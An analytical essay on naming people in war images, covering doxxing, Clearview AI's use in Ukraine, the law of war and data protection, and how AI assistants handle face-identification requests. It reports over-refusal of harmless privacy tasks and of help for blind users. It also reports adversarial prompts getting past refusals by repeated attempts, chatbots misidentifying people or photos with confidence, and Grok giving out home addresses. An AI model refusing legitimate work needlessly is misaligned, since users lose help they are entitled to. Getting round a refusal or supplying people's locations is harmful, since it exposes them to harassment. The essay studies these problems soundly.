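The fourth premise requires a forecast, and the person who makes it is not harmed if it is wrong. According to Molas, a 2017 study of doxxing in peacetime found that victims often locked or deleted their social media accounts within two weeks, and that much of the harm came from later harassment campaigns. In war the consequences can be worse. In 2015 a group that supported Islamic State published the details of more than 1,300 American military and other personnel, apparently as a list of people to kill.

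Withholding a name can also do harm if a false story is hurting somebody else. If people are sending death threats to the wrong man, naming the right one might stop them, although a statement that it was not him and that he was in another country should be tried first. Douglas seems right that even when all four premises of the argument hold, they justify publishing only the details needed to show the wrongdoing. They never justify publishing an address or a sister's telephone number, which only help people find someone.

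### Giving the name only to prosecutors

An investigator can refute a false story publicly and give the person's name privately to a court or prosecutor. The International Criminal Court has had an online portal for submitting evidence since 2023. Bellingcat and Global Legal Action Network's methodology for court-focused work bars investigators from contacting a source without permission and leaves judgments about the legality of an attack to others.

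Withholding a suspect's name from the public protects both a wrongly suspected person from a crowd and the case itself. A suspect who reads his name online can delete his posts or avoid countries that might arrest him. A witness who has seen his face under the headline "war criminal" can no longer identify him without that influence.

Prosecutors who are given a name privately may do nothing with it. Russia does not hand over its soldiers, and a prosecutor in a country at war is not neutral. Ukrainian agencies have published suspects' names themselves, so an investigator can't count on secrecy. Private submissions also don't get the outside criticism that exposes mistakes. An error in a confidential file may last for years, whereas the Minneapolis gun-shop rumour collapsed within days because it was public.

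For most suspects below the rank of commander, it is still better to start by giving the name privately to prosecutors. The investigator can publish the evidence about the event and the unit, and name the man later if a court charges him or if officials ignore strong evidence for a long time. Waiting does the public little harm if prosecutors already have the name. This does not work for a propagandist, because deceiving people under a false name is usually not a crime, so a prosecutor would have no use for his real name.

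### Clearview AI in Ukraine

Ukraine's government has named enemy soldiers on a scale that no newsroom could match. Clearview AI offered the government free access to its face search days after the invasion, and the defence ministry began using it in March 2022 (Dave (2022), in *Ukraine uses facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, minister says*). By mid-April, officials had run more than 8,600 searches. The volunteer "IT Army" had told 582 Russian families that a relative had died, according to Fox LA's *Ukraine using facial recognition to identify dead Russians, contact families* (2022), which summarises a Washington Post report. The volunteers said in a video that they would look for a soldier's relatives and friends on social media, tell one of them about the death and "attach a photo of the body" (The Week's *Ukraine uses facial recognition to send photos of dead Russian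 soldiers*).

By November 2023 the company had counted at least 350,000 searches, and more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using the tool. They had identified over 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials, according to TIME (Bergengruen, *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*). The interior ministry ran a searchable site naming more than 71,000 dead Russians, to contradict Moscow's account of its losses and let families find their relatives.

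Nobody outside the programme has measured how many of these names are right. Clearview claims 99.85 per cent accuracy, but its gallery then held 40 billion pictures. Even at one false match per four billion comparisons, about the best result in NIST's tests on mugshots, each search would return ten false matches on average. Corroboration can remove many of these, but the officials' pictures are often much worse than mugshots, and some showed partly burned faces. Sarah Ashbridge, a specialist in recovering dead soldiers, warned that decomposition could produce a "significant percentage of wrong identifications", according to a spring 2022 Moscow Times article, *Amid Official Silence, Russian Soldiers’ Families Get Answers From the Enemy*.

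The article describes what such contact was like for families. One family saw a photograph from Bucha of a dead man who closely resembled their son, hoped it was fake, and later confirmed his death. In another case, Ukrainian accounts announced a soldier's death on the page of the recording studio he owned and messaged people on his friends list. The newspaper could not establish whether he was dead. A third soldier's mother feared the worst after a Ukrainian woman found his phone book in an abandoned position, but her son had only lost it in a retreat. This case involved no software, but a false match would put a family through the same fear.

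Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told CNN that about four in five of the families' replies were hostile. Some of the others thanked the Ukrainians or asked to collect the body (Slashdot's *How Ukraine Uses Facial Recognition Technology to Identify Dead Russian Soldiers*, a repost of the interview). So some families wanted the information, but the messages seem unlikely to turn families against the war. The mother whose son turned out to be alive came to hate her government more, but her family had opposed the invasion from the start.

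The tool's best results have mostly involved identifying living people, which did not require publishing their names. Prosecutors for Crimea told TIME that they used it to identify 198 Ukrainian children taken to Russia or Russian-held territory. They also identified more than 70 members of a pro-Russian militia, whom the authorities could arrest when they entered territory under Ukrainian control.

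Privacy International, a campaign group, called on Clearview to end its work in Ukraine because its facial recognition software could mistake civilians for soldiers. Tetiana Avdieieva, a human rights lawyer in Kyiv, worries that officials could use the same searches against activists after the war. Ukrainian investigators were already using the software to identify drug dealers. A Clearview prototype would also follow a face match with automated research on the person's background and associates (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*).

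### Myrotvorets and other lists of enemies

Since 2014 the Ukrainian website Myrotvorets ("Peacemaker") has published the personal details of people it considers enemies of the country. In April 2015 gunmen killed a former member of parliament and a pro-Russian journalist in Kyiv, a day apart, shortly after the site had published details about them. Nobody has shown that the killers used the site. In May 2016 it published contact details for thousands of journalists who had obtained press accreditation from the Donetsk separatists, and some of them received threats. Reporters needed this accreditation to work in the area, so having it was not evidence that they supported the separatists.

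Almost no step of the argument for publication applies to the site. It does not refute a particular false claim, it labels both fighters and reporters "enemy", and it publishes details that help people find those it lists. Whatever its founders intended, the site practices what Douglas calls targeting doxxing.

Russian groups do the same. Molas lists the hacker group RaHDit, which published data on more than 3,000 people it called mercenaries and 7,700 members of Ukraine's Azov force. Another project, NemeZida, claimed to have identified 800 soldiers who took part in Ukraine's attack on the Kursk region. These figures come from outlets sympathetic to Moscow and may be inflated.

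Campaigns to identify Israeli soldiers start from the soldiers' own posts. During the war in Gaza, soldiers shared videos of themselves blowing up homes or posing with residents' belongings, often under their own names. Journalists republished some of these posts with names and units. The Hind Rajab Foundation, a Belgian group founded in 2024, collects such posts and files criminal complaints in countries the soldiers visit. In January 2025 a Brazilian judge ordered the police to investigate a soldier on holiday there. He left the country with help from Israeli diplomats. Days later Israel's army told the media to hide the names and faces of soldiers up to the rank of colonel in interviews. In July 2025 Belgian police questioned two Israelis at a music festival and released them.

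When a soldier publishes the post himself, most of the doubt about his identity is gone because nobody has to match a face. His claim to privacy is also weaker, since he chose to show the demolition publicly. To decide whether the demolition was a crime, a court would still need to know who ordered it and whether it had a military reason. The foundation's complaints serve a recognised public purpose, but publicising them while a soldier is abroad reveals roughly where he is and warns him to leave. If the aim is a trial, the foundation would do better to file quietly and announce the case after the police have acted.

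### Soldiers, prisoners and the dead in the law of war

The law of war gives soldiers who are still fighting little protection against being named. The Lieber Institute's *Doxing Enemy Soldiers and the Law of War* (2022), by the law professors Eric Jensen and Sean Watts, concludes that a state may generally publish their identities to weaken morale, encourage surrender or find suspected war criminals. The state may not offer the public a reward for killing them or publish details to bring harm to their families. Revealing very sensitive details out of cruelty, with no military purpose, is also unlawful.

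Prisoners are much better protected. Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires the state holding them to protect them against "insults and public curiosity". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in its 2020 commentary that this normally rules out publishing anything that identifies an individual prisoner, with rare exceptions, such as when a prisoner is senior or wanted by a court. Jensen and Watts think the ICRC reads "public" too broadly, and point out that states have published images of prisoners. But they agree that naming prisoners online probably breaks the rule, because state practice mostly involves images that don't identify anyone. The Convention binds states, so a newspaper that publishes a prisoner's name does not breach Article 13, though the state that supplied the picture may have.

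Ukraine's "Look for Your Own" site, which showed captured as well as dead Russians, is hard to reconcile with this. Its manager, Viktor Andrusiv, told critics that the project had served an exclusively humanitarian purpose from the beginning (Andrusiv, in *The “Look for Your Own” Project*). Many Russian families did need information, since they heard nothing from their own army, but a public gallery was not the only way to provide it. Ukraine also ran a hotline, "Come Back Alive from Ukraine", where relatives could ask privately about a particular soldier.

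Civilians in occupied territory have similar protection under the Fourth Geneva Convention, even if nobody has detained them. An occupying army would probably violate it by publishing a resident's name to shame or intimidate them.

Lawyers disagree about whether it is lawful to contact the families of enemy dead directly. Graf and Neumann (2022) argue that face recognition is a lawful way to identify bodies, and that states might have a duty to use it where feasible, though only alongside other methods. But the First Geneva Convention requires states to send information about the dead to their own side through official information bureaux and the ICRC's tracing agency. Graf and Neumann conclude that sending relatives pictures of a corpse contradicts this system and violates the relatives' right to private and family life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Jensen and Watts answer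 that the First Convention neither requires nor forbids direct contact, so a message meant to inform is lawful, but one meant to mock or terrorise may not be.

Graf and Neumann have the better argument about the photographs. The volunteers could inform a mother without sending a picture of her son's body, and their own account suggests that they routinely attached one. Ukraine's legal responsibility also depends on how closely it directed the volunteers.

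### Data protection and doxxing laws

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a name linked to a living person's picture as personal data. It generally forbids processing biometric data, such as a face template, to identify someone, unless an exception applies. GIJN's guide cites legal advice that most public face search tools conflict with the GDPR. The regulation does not cover the dead, though member states can set their own rules.

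Article 85 requires each member state to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism, and to provide exemptions where necessary, so the exemptions differ from country to country. They are not only for professionals. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Latvian man who had filmed officers in a police station and posted the video on YouTube. It held that this could count as journalism if his sole purpose was to inform the public, but that not everything posted online qualifies. An unpaid volunteer who exposes a staged video may therefore have a defence that somebody who posts a list of "enemies" lacks.

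Laws against doxxing itself mostly depend on the publisher's intention or manner:

- Germany has punished the publication of personal data since 2021 if it is likely, and evidently meant, to put the person at risk of serious crime.
- The Netherlands made it a crime in 2024 to obtain or publish someone's details in order to frighten them, seriously harass them or obstruct their work. The maximum sentence is two years.
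- Australia's offence, also from 2024, covers publishing personal data in a menacing or harassing way and carries up to six years in prison, or seven if the victim's race, religion or a similar characteristic was the reason.
- Hong Kong created its offence in 2021, after protesters had doxxed police officers and government supporters had doxxed protesters. The maximum is five years.

These laws would rarely apply to a careful fact-checker, even one whose article leads to harassment. The greater danger is that officials use the laws to stop people from exposing abuse. Molas cites a chapter by the legal scholar Anne Cheung, who proposed that Hong Kong consider a public interest defence for disclosures that hold officials to account. Without such a defence, a citizen who identifies a violent police officer could face the same charge as someone who publishes the officer's address to frighten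 him.

### Rulings on face databases

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV. The ban is on building databases, so it does not clearly cover an investigator who searches for a face on an existing site, although the GDPR still applies. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Ukrainian civil society groups fear that the country's reliance on Clearview could complicate its bid to join the EU.

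By late 2023, authorities in Austria, France, Greece, Italy and the UK had found that Clearview broke their data protection laws. The Dutch regulator fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no offices in these countries, which makes fines hard to collect.

The British case shows how slowly such rulings take effect. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI £7.5 million for scraping images of UK residents (ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025)). A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator had no jurisdiction. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal disagreed and sent the case back for a full hearing (Figueiredo (2025), in *Clearview AI sees court back UK privacy regulator in jurisdiction fight*). Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal scheduled three days of argument in October 2026. The company denies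 that its service monitors people's behaviour, which is one way a foreign firm can fall under the law, and warns that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Privacy International, which intervened in the case, argues that working for foreign police forces does not exempt Clearview (Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Because the dispute has been about jurisdiction, more than four years after the fine the tribunals had still not finally decided whether the scraping was lawful.

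In the United States, people whose pictures Clearview had collected sued under privacy laws such as Illinois's and agreed to a settlement that would have given them a stake in the company. A federal appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026, calling its benefits "meager" and finding that nobody representing the nationwide group had agreed to it (Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*). The judges also thought the deal largely preserved the lawyers' chance of a large future payment (Bilyk (2026), *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*).

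## What AI assistants do when asked who is in a picture

Someone who can't use Clearview AI can still upload a frame from a war video to a general-purpose AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok and ask who is in it. The answer depends heavily on which company runs the assistant. Anthropic has Claude refuse to name anyone from a picture, while Google's Gemini has readily named public figures. OpenAI's usage policies for ChatGPT don't directly address a question about a single photograph.

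### Where the name comes from

An assistant can name a famous face without searching a gallery. Developers train assistants on many pictures and texts from the internet, so a face that often appears beside one name becomes linked to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* explains that GPT-4 could recognise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online. GPT-4 was therefore far less useful for naming strangers than Clearview AI or PimEyes. It also gave no similarity score, so a user could not set a threshold or work out how often a stranger would match.

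Assistants can also infer names from context, such as a caption, a name tape on a uniform or a well-known person standing nearby. Newer models can look for more clues. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop an image and search the web while working on an answer. An ordinary conscript probably has too few pictures online for a model to recognize his face, but a web page that reuses the footage may name him. If that page is the source of a false claim, the assistant repeats the claim to the person trying to check it.

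### The restriction of 2023

In March 2023 Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, began testing an assistant built on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The test group grew from nearly 200 people to 16,000 by September, and its members requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, relatives who had died and themselves.

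During the test, OpenAI's system began to blur faces or leave out descriptions of them. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) called the result "frustrating and disappointing" for blind users, who hoped to learn what a sighted person sees by looking around. The organisation stressed that it was not asking for the system to name people, which it said raised complicated legal issues.

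Accuracy was a concern as well as privacy. ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities* reports that GPT-4 had misidentified a famous technology executive. Microsoft, whose Bing chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, blurred faces in photos that users uploaded.

Blurring a face before the model receives the picture hides everything the face could show, including a beard or a wound. Training a model to refuse leaves the picture intact and can be more selective. OpenAI chose refusal training for the public release of GPT-4V. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the model's safety tests, the company was designing ways for the Be My Eyes tool to describe faces without naming anyone. It hoped eventually to let blind users identify people as sighted people do.

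OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse when a user asked who someone was or whether two pictures showed the same person. A user therefore could not have used GPT-4V to compare a suspect clip of Zelensky with a genuine one, although naming him would not have exposed anyone. OpenAI left open whether models should identify public figures, such as the mathematician Alan Turing.

### The companies' written rules

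Anthropic has the strictest rule. *Vision*, its current guide for developers, states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". The guide makes no exception for presidents or generals. It refers readers to the company's usage policy, which is narrower because much of it depends on the user's purpose.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans facial recognition to target or track people without their consent. It also bans unmasking anonymous people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, and gives doxxing as an example. The policy allows journalism that does not serve a banned purpose, so a reporter trying to confirm that a video shows a wanted commander would not clearly break it, but Claude should still refuse to give the name. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers.

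OpenAI's rules leave more to interpretation. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban users from building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. They also ban real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as matching passers-by on a live camera feed to their names. Neither ban covers a user who uploads one still from a video that is already online.

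A broader rule against compromising other people's privacy might cover that user. Banned conduct includes collecting or distributing private or sensitive information about people without their authorisation. A site like Myrotvorets would break this rule if it used OpenAI's tools to do this. The rule is harder to apply to a fact-checker who asks which actor is playing a soldier, because the answer depends on whether the actor's name counts as private. Intelligence agencies and police forces need OpenAI's approval before using its services for their work.

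OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives more guidance on what is private:

- ChatGPT must not provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online.
- Whether information is private depends partly on context.
- For public figures, the assistant should provide facts that are generally public and unlikely to cause harm. It may give a mayor's office number but not her personal one.

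Under the Model Spec's privacy rule, a soldier's open VKontakte page does not make it acceptable for ChatGPT to link him to a video. The rule does not mention photographs, so applying it to faces is an inference. But it would be odd if the assistant had to withhold a conscript's details from someone who knew his name but could give his name to someone who had only his picture.

Neither users nor developers can override this rule, even for a good cause. A journalist's purpose therefore makes no difference if the information is private, whereas Anthropic's policy takes the purpose into account. But ChatGPT may work with personal information that the user supplies. OpenAI's example is turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT could translate a Russian caption that names a soldier, provided it added no personal details.

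OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenagers, outdated guidance and how assistants explain their limits. None mentions privacy, so the rule has probably stayed the same. One change clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter when a user asks, for example, which actress is playing the victim in a photograph of a bombed hospital.

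In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI (the company behind Grok) had in place for users in November 2025, and found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity. Someone refused by one assistant can try another within seconds, so the protection these rules provide depends largely on the most permissive popular assistant.

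### What the companies' tests measure

Written rules show how a company intends its models to behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. System cards give some evidence of how well a model follows such rules, though OpenAI has not reported the same tests for every model.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would identify people using public collections of celebrity photographs and pictures of members of the US Congress. It used pictures of employees to represent private and semi-private people. The model refused more than 98 per cent of requests to name someone, and its accuracy was 0 per cent.

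GPT-4V's score of zero in OpenAI's accuracy tests is what one would expect from a model that almost always refuses to choose. The tests offered five possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time. The score therefore does not show that GPT-4V was unable to recognise the faces. The tests also contained no soldiers, prisoners or blurred stills from Telegram.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini separates ordinary requests from adversarial ones, in which the tester tries to get around the refusal. A score of 1 means the model passed every time.

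| Model | Year of test | Ordinary requests | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 2023 | Refused more than 98% | Not reported separately |
| o1 | 2025 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| o3 | 2025 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | No score for naming people | No score for naming people |

Even at a pass rate of 95 per cent, a determined user may get past the refusal by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, 14 attempts would give about a 51 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁴). At o1's pass rate, three attempts would give about 54 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one approach may refuse similar ones, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't predict how often it happens. A name obtained this way may also be wrong.

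OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports image-test scores between 0.966 and 0.999 for hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, but none for naming people. To forecast how often the model would break its content rules, OpenAI had it answer real ChatGPT conversations again. The company left out conversations that included images, so the forecast does not cover requests about photographs.

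One possible explanation for the missing score is that OpenAI dropped the test because its models already passed the ordinary version every time. The company does say that some of its older tests had become too easy to measure progress, but that would not explain dropping the adversarial version, which o4-mini and o1 often failed. Another is that OpenAI relaxed its rule for public figures, so a test that counted every name as a failure no longer made sense. The card does not show which explanation is right. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists cards published since then for newer models, including the GPT-6 family.

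A model that refused every question about every person would pass all these tests, but a fact-checker also needs to know how often a model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI measured this for text, and o3 complied with 84 per cent of harmless requests. OpenAI reported no equivalent score for pictures of people, so the cards do not show how often an assistant refuses to confirm that a video shows a head of state.

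### What users get

In an informal comparison in July 2025, Gemini and models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba recognised Barack Obama in a photograph from his 2008 campaign. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 replied that it could not help, and Claude described a person speaking in what looked like a library or bookshop. None of the models named a man who was not a public figure, and Gemini and two others replied that his picture contained nobody notable.

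Some wrong answers seem to have come from context. Shown a picture of Mark Zuckerberg with his wife, Priscilla Chan, Mistral's model identified the woman as Sheryl Sandberg, a former colleague of Zuckerberg's who looks nothing like Chan but often appeared in photographs with him. For a poster of a new superhero film, Mistral's and Meta's models listed actors from earlier films about the same characters. A model might similarly identify a bearded man next to Ramzan Kadyrov as a well-known Chechen commander, and the answer would look like face recognition to the user.

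A refusal can also mislead. Mistral's model replied that it could not identify people in images, although it had just named Obama. A user who believed this might conclude that the man in the picture was unknown, or that the technology could not recognise anyone. Claude's description of the scene was more useful to an investigator because it gave the visible details without suggesting that nobody could know the name.

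The comparison used only a handful of pictures, and newer models have replaced all those it tested. Its results for Claude still match Anthropic's documentation, but in a small test in 2026 Claude could infer a name from visible context. A user may therefore get a name even when the assistant refuses to recognise the face.

Grok's users have done more than ask it for names. They also had it "unmask" the agent in Minneapolis. People on X supplied the name themselves, so an assistant that refused to name anyone could have caused the same trouble by agreeing to edit the picture.

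Assistants can also be one part of a longer process. In 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's camera glasses with a face search site and a language model to find the names of strangers they passed. The site recognised the faces and the model only extracted details from the web pages the site found, so a rule forbidding the model to recognise faces would not have stopped the project.

### Errors on war photographs

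AI assistants can misidentify the person in a war picture even when the user doesn't want a name. In August 2025, X users asked Grok about a photograph of an emaciated girl in her mother's arms, which a photographer for the news agency AFP had taken in Gaza City that month. Grok replied that it showed a different girl, in Yemen, in 2018.

Grok's answer misidentified the picture and falsely claimed that it was recycled. Old pictures do circulate with new captions, so the answer sounded like a routine fact-check. It gave people who doubted that there was starvation in Gaza a reason to dismiss a genuine photograph, and a French member of parliament who had shared the picture was accused of spreading disinformation. Grok may have answered this way because pictures of starving children in Yemen had appeared widely in 2018. If so, it matched the new picture to a familiar one that resembled it,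 as a face search does when it returns a lookalike. AFP's records of the photographer, place and date were much better evidence, because they did not depend on resemblance.

Other assistants make similar mistakes. Also in 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked seven chatbots where, when and by whom news photographs were taken, and none answered reliably. The task is harder than recognising a famous face, because the model has to find the particular photograph instead of describing one like it.

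Grok also misjudged genuine images during the war with Iran in 2026, including the footage of Netanyahu. Journalists reported these errors, but nobody counts Grok's correct answers, so these cases don't show how often it is wrong.

Errors by a popular assistant also spread differently from those of a single anonymous account, because many users who ask about the same picture may get the same wrong answer, and each can post it as if they had checked independently. Asking the assistant again is weak corroboration because it may repeat its mistake. Asking a different company's assistant is better, but both may find the same false posts when they search the web.

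OpenAI and Anthropic have warned against relying on their models to check whether images are genuine or claims are true. GPT-4V was inconsistent at detecting disinformation in images that testers showed it, and the result seemed to depend on how well known and how recent the false claim was. OpenAI concluded that nobody should use the model to verify whether something was true. Newer models are much more capable, but Anthropic still warned in 2026 that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated and may be wrong if asked. An assistant's confident verdict that a video is fake therefore does not replace finding the original recording.

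Some limits come from what the assistant receives. Claude gets none of an image's metadata, so it cannot use a time or location stored in the file. It also sees only the first frame of an animated image, and a single frame was enough to start the rumour about Netanyahu's six fingers.

Claude also works from a smaller copy of a large picture. According to Anthropic, a still of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels shrinks to 2,576 by 1,449 on its newer models and 1,456 by 819 on its older ones. A shoulder badge 60 pixels wide shrinks to about 40 pixels, or 23 on an older model, so it might be legible in the original but not in Claude's copy. Uploading a close-up of the badge avoids most of the loss, but the investigator should also include the whole picture, since the surroundings help to interpret the badge.

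Assistants can still make mistakes about a person once they have a name. OpenAI tested its 2025 models on questions about people, using publicly available facts. According to its system card, o3 invented information in 33 per cent of cases and o4-mini in 48 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the older o1. OpenAI has since retired these models, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but they show why a correct name does not make the rest of an answer reliable. An assistant could correctly recognise a general and then attribute to him a command he never held.

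Assistants are more useful for geolocation than for identifying people, because an investigator can check a proposed location against a satellite map. A proposed name for an unknown soldier is much harder to check, and the soldier may be harmed before anyone checks it.

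## How an AI assistant should answer such requests

A reader who doubts a video of a president and a stranger who wants to threaten a conscript's mother may both ask an AI assistant, "Who is this?" Companies can have their assistants refuse all such requests, answer only about public figures, judge each request by its context, or give fuller answers to vetted investigators.

### Four positions

Anthropic takes the strictest position and has Claude refuse to name anyone from an image. The best argument for this rule is that users gain nothing by lying, because Claude doesn't have to judge whether a man is famous enough to name or whether someone who claims to be a reporter is one. The rule prevents wrong names as well as right ones. It also gives up less than one might expect in the most important cases, because a person who asks whether a video shows Zelensky already has the name.

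A looser rule lets assistants name only public figures. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4 in 2023, according to ID Tech Wire. The version it released that September refused to name even celebrities and politicians. The best argument for the looser rule is that many damaging claims about a war concern its leaders. Anyone can look up a leader's face, so an assistant that names him helps many people without exposing anyone.

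It is hard to decide who counts as a public figure. Marianna Vyshemirsky was a hospital patient whose photograph was published around the world, and a rule based on how public the picture is would treat her like a minister. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) uses such a rule in a privacy check on photographs. News photos, video screenshots and security footage all count as public, and an image passes if it is unclear whether the person is private. That may be reasonable for choosing research images, but as a rule for naming people it would expose nearly every soldier and prisoner in war footage. The person's role is a better test. Heads of government, ministers and senior commanders would count as public figures, but a conscript in a viral clip would not.

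Software that matched faces only against a short list of public figures would still misidentify some private people. If the list had 5,000 people and the software wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million, a private person's face would match somebody on the list about 0.5 per cent of the time (5,000 ÷ 1,000,000). In a million uploaded pictures of private people, about 5,000 would be wrongly identified as a public figure, such as a minister or a general. The error rate would probably be higher for blurred war footage.

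Supporters of judging requests by context object that a fixed rule treats a historian with a photograph from 1945 the same as a man hunting a deserter. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, judges harm in general by context, although the company applies a flat rule to identifying faces. It asks Claude to weigh costs and benefits, including how likely harm is "given a plausible set of reasons behind a request". It also treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that other people freely choose to do with its help.

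An assistant can examine the picture and the wording of the question, but it can't verify what users say about themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec tells ChatGPT never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. That is sensible, because if the right answer could persuade an assistant to name someone, a good liar could get the name. Judging by context therefore works best when the assistant gives the user's account little weight.

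The company that runs an assistant can make checks that the assistant can't make within a conversation. It could ask a newsroom or a war crimes unit for proof of identity and an agreement not to publish unreviewed names, then log every search and withdraw access after misuse. Microsoft already makes customers apply for face comparison, and Bellingcat vets its volunteers. This would give strong tools to people who document killings while keeping them from anonymous accounts on X.

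But vetting investigators doesn't check whether their identifications are correct. A vetted reporter searching with a poor-quality image gets as many lookalikes as anyone else. The process would also favour governments and large newsrooms over a local journalist in Sudan. Tools approved for one purpose tend to be used for others, too. Ukrainian investigators received Clearview AI because of the war, but they also used it to identify drug dealers.

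### The argument for refusing

The case for refusing to name people in war images rests on four premises:

1. Naming someone from such an image can bring them grave harm.
2. The assistant cannot verify why the user wants the name.
3. The assistant may well give a wrong name with confidence.
4. Refusing reduces the harm.

A person could accept all four claims and still think that assistants should answer. The argument for refusing also requires that the harm refusal prevents outweigh the help it withholds. Much of the disagreement is about whether it does, and the answer differs from one kind of person to another.

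The premise about grave harm clearly holds for prisoners, conscripts, witnesses and victims, but not for a head of state, whom hostile people can already name. Senior commanders fall in between. Enemy forces probably know a general's name, but an assistant that recognises him in a soldier's holiday snapshot could reveal where he was that day. A false match also harms a stranger by linking them to a general's crimes.

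Most people who ask about a soldier are probably just curious, but identifying him can do harm even if few users are malicious. Suppose 10,000 people upload the same frame of an unknown conscript and ten of them want to threaten his family. An assistant that answers them all satisfies the curiosity of 9,990 people and tells the other ten who he is. If the frame showed a president instead, those ten would learn nothing they could use.

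Users can also disguise what they want. Mehrotra (2026) reported in October, in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts*, that such prompts could get chatbots to give help that stalkers might use to spy on victims. An assistant that names a soldier for any user who mentions a fact-check would be easy to manipulate in the same way.

Recent models still guess at names and can get them wrong. In an experiment in *Contrastive Privacy* (2026), researchers obscured a picture that included the actor Leonardo DiCaprio and asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro who was in it. It named the politician Nigel Farage and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and gave different names when the researchers repeated the question, so a user who asks only once sees a single confident answer and no sign that it varies.

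AI models can misidentify people even in famous photographs. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced a public figure's face with an invented one in 132 well-known photographs and asked models who was in the picture. The worst performer still named the missing person in 72.7 per cent of its answers. Models were apparently recalling the original photograph. Some could tell the two faces apart when shown only the faces, but accepted the whole edited picture as genuine. This is a serious weakness in a tool for checking images, because a forger can start from a famous photograph.

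Supporters of naming can reply that models will improve, and improvement does weaken the case for refusing to recognise a president. When asked whether the picture was authentic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 named the missing person in 23.5 per cent of its answers, a much lower rate than many other models. But a more accurate assistant would also name more conscripts correctly, and a correct name can be more dangerous to them than a wrong one, so better models strengthen the case for refusing to recognise private people.

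The strongest objection to refusal is that it will not protect a soldier from enemy intelligence, because face search engines remain available. Anyone can try PimEyes, and an army has better tools. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* reports that Clearview AI's prototype can also look for possible addresses and employers.

Refusing can still protect him from people who act on impulse. The crowd that abused two men called Steve Grove used whatever was easiest, and having to visit another site with a payment page would have put some of them off. Nobody has measured how many people give up after a refusal. Refusing removes most of the harm that casual users would cause if nine in ten give up, and none if they all switch to a more permissive assistant, although the company that refuses at least doesn't supply the name itself.

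Refusals can also block people who are trying to protect someone. *PriCBMs* (2026) asked models to list the kinds of private content in pictures, which could help a user decide what to blur before posting. GPT-5.5 refused 65 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the set of pictures, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 92 to 99 per cent. The researchers suspect that built-in safety mechanisms caused the refusals. The task did not ask for names, so refusing protected no one's identity. Blind users also lost help in 2023, when OpenAI's system withheld descriptions of faces as well as names.

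If a user asks about a deepfake video of a president, an assistant's refusal to recognise the face would do little harm, because a good deepfake has the right face anyway. Refusing to discuss the video at all would do the user a lot of harm.

### Refusals that still help someone to find a person

An assistant can decline to give private information but still tell the user where to find it. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, describes three ways AI companies can assist doxxing. Their chatbots can supply an address, their chatbots can tell the user where to look, and the companies can lobby to keep the right to collect public records in bulk. Sherman focuses on data brokers, firms that collect and sell personal details, often for a few dollars.

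When journalists at Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, it returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them and current work addresses for four more. This makes naming someone from a photograph much more dangerous. If an assistant would both identify faces and give out addresses, a user with a photograph of a soldier could get his parents' address in two questions.

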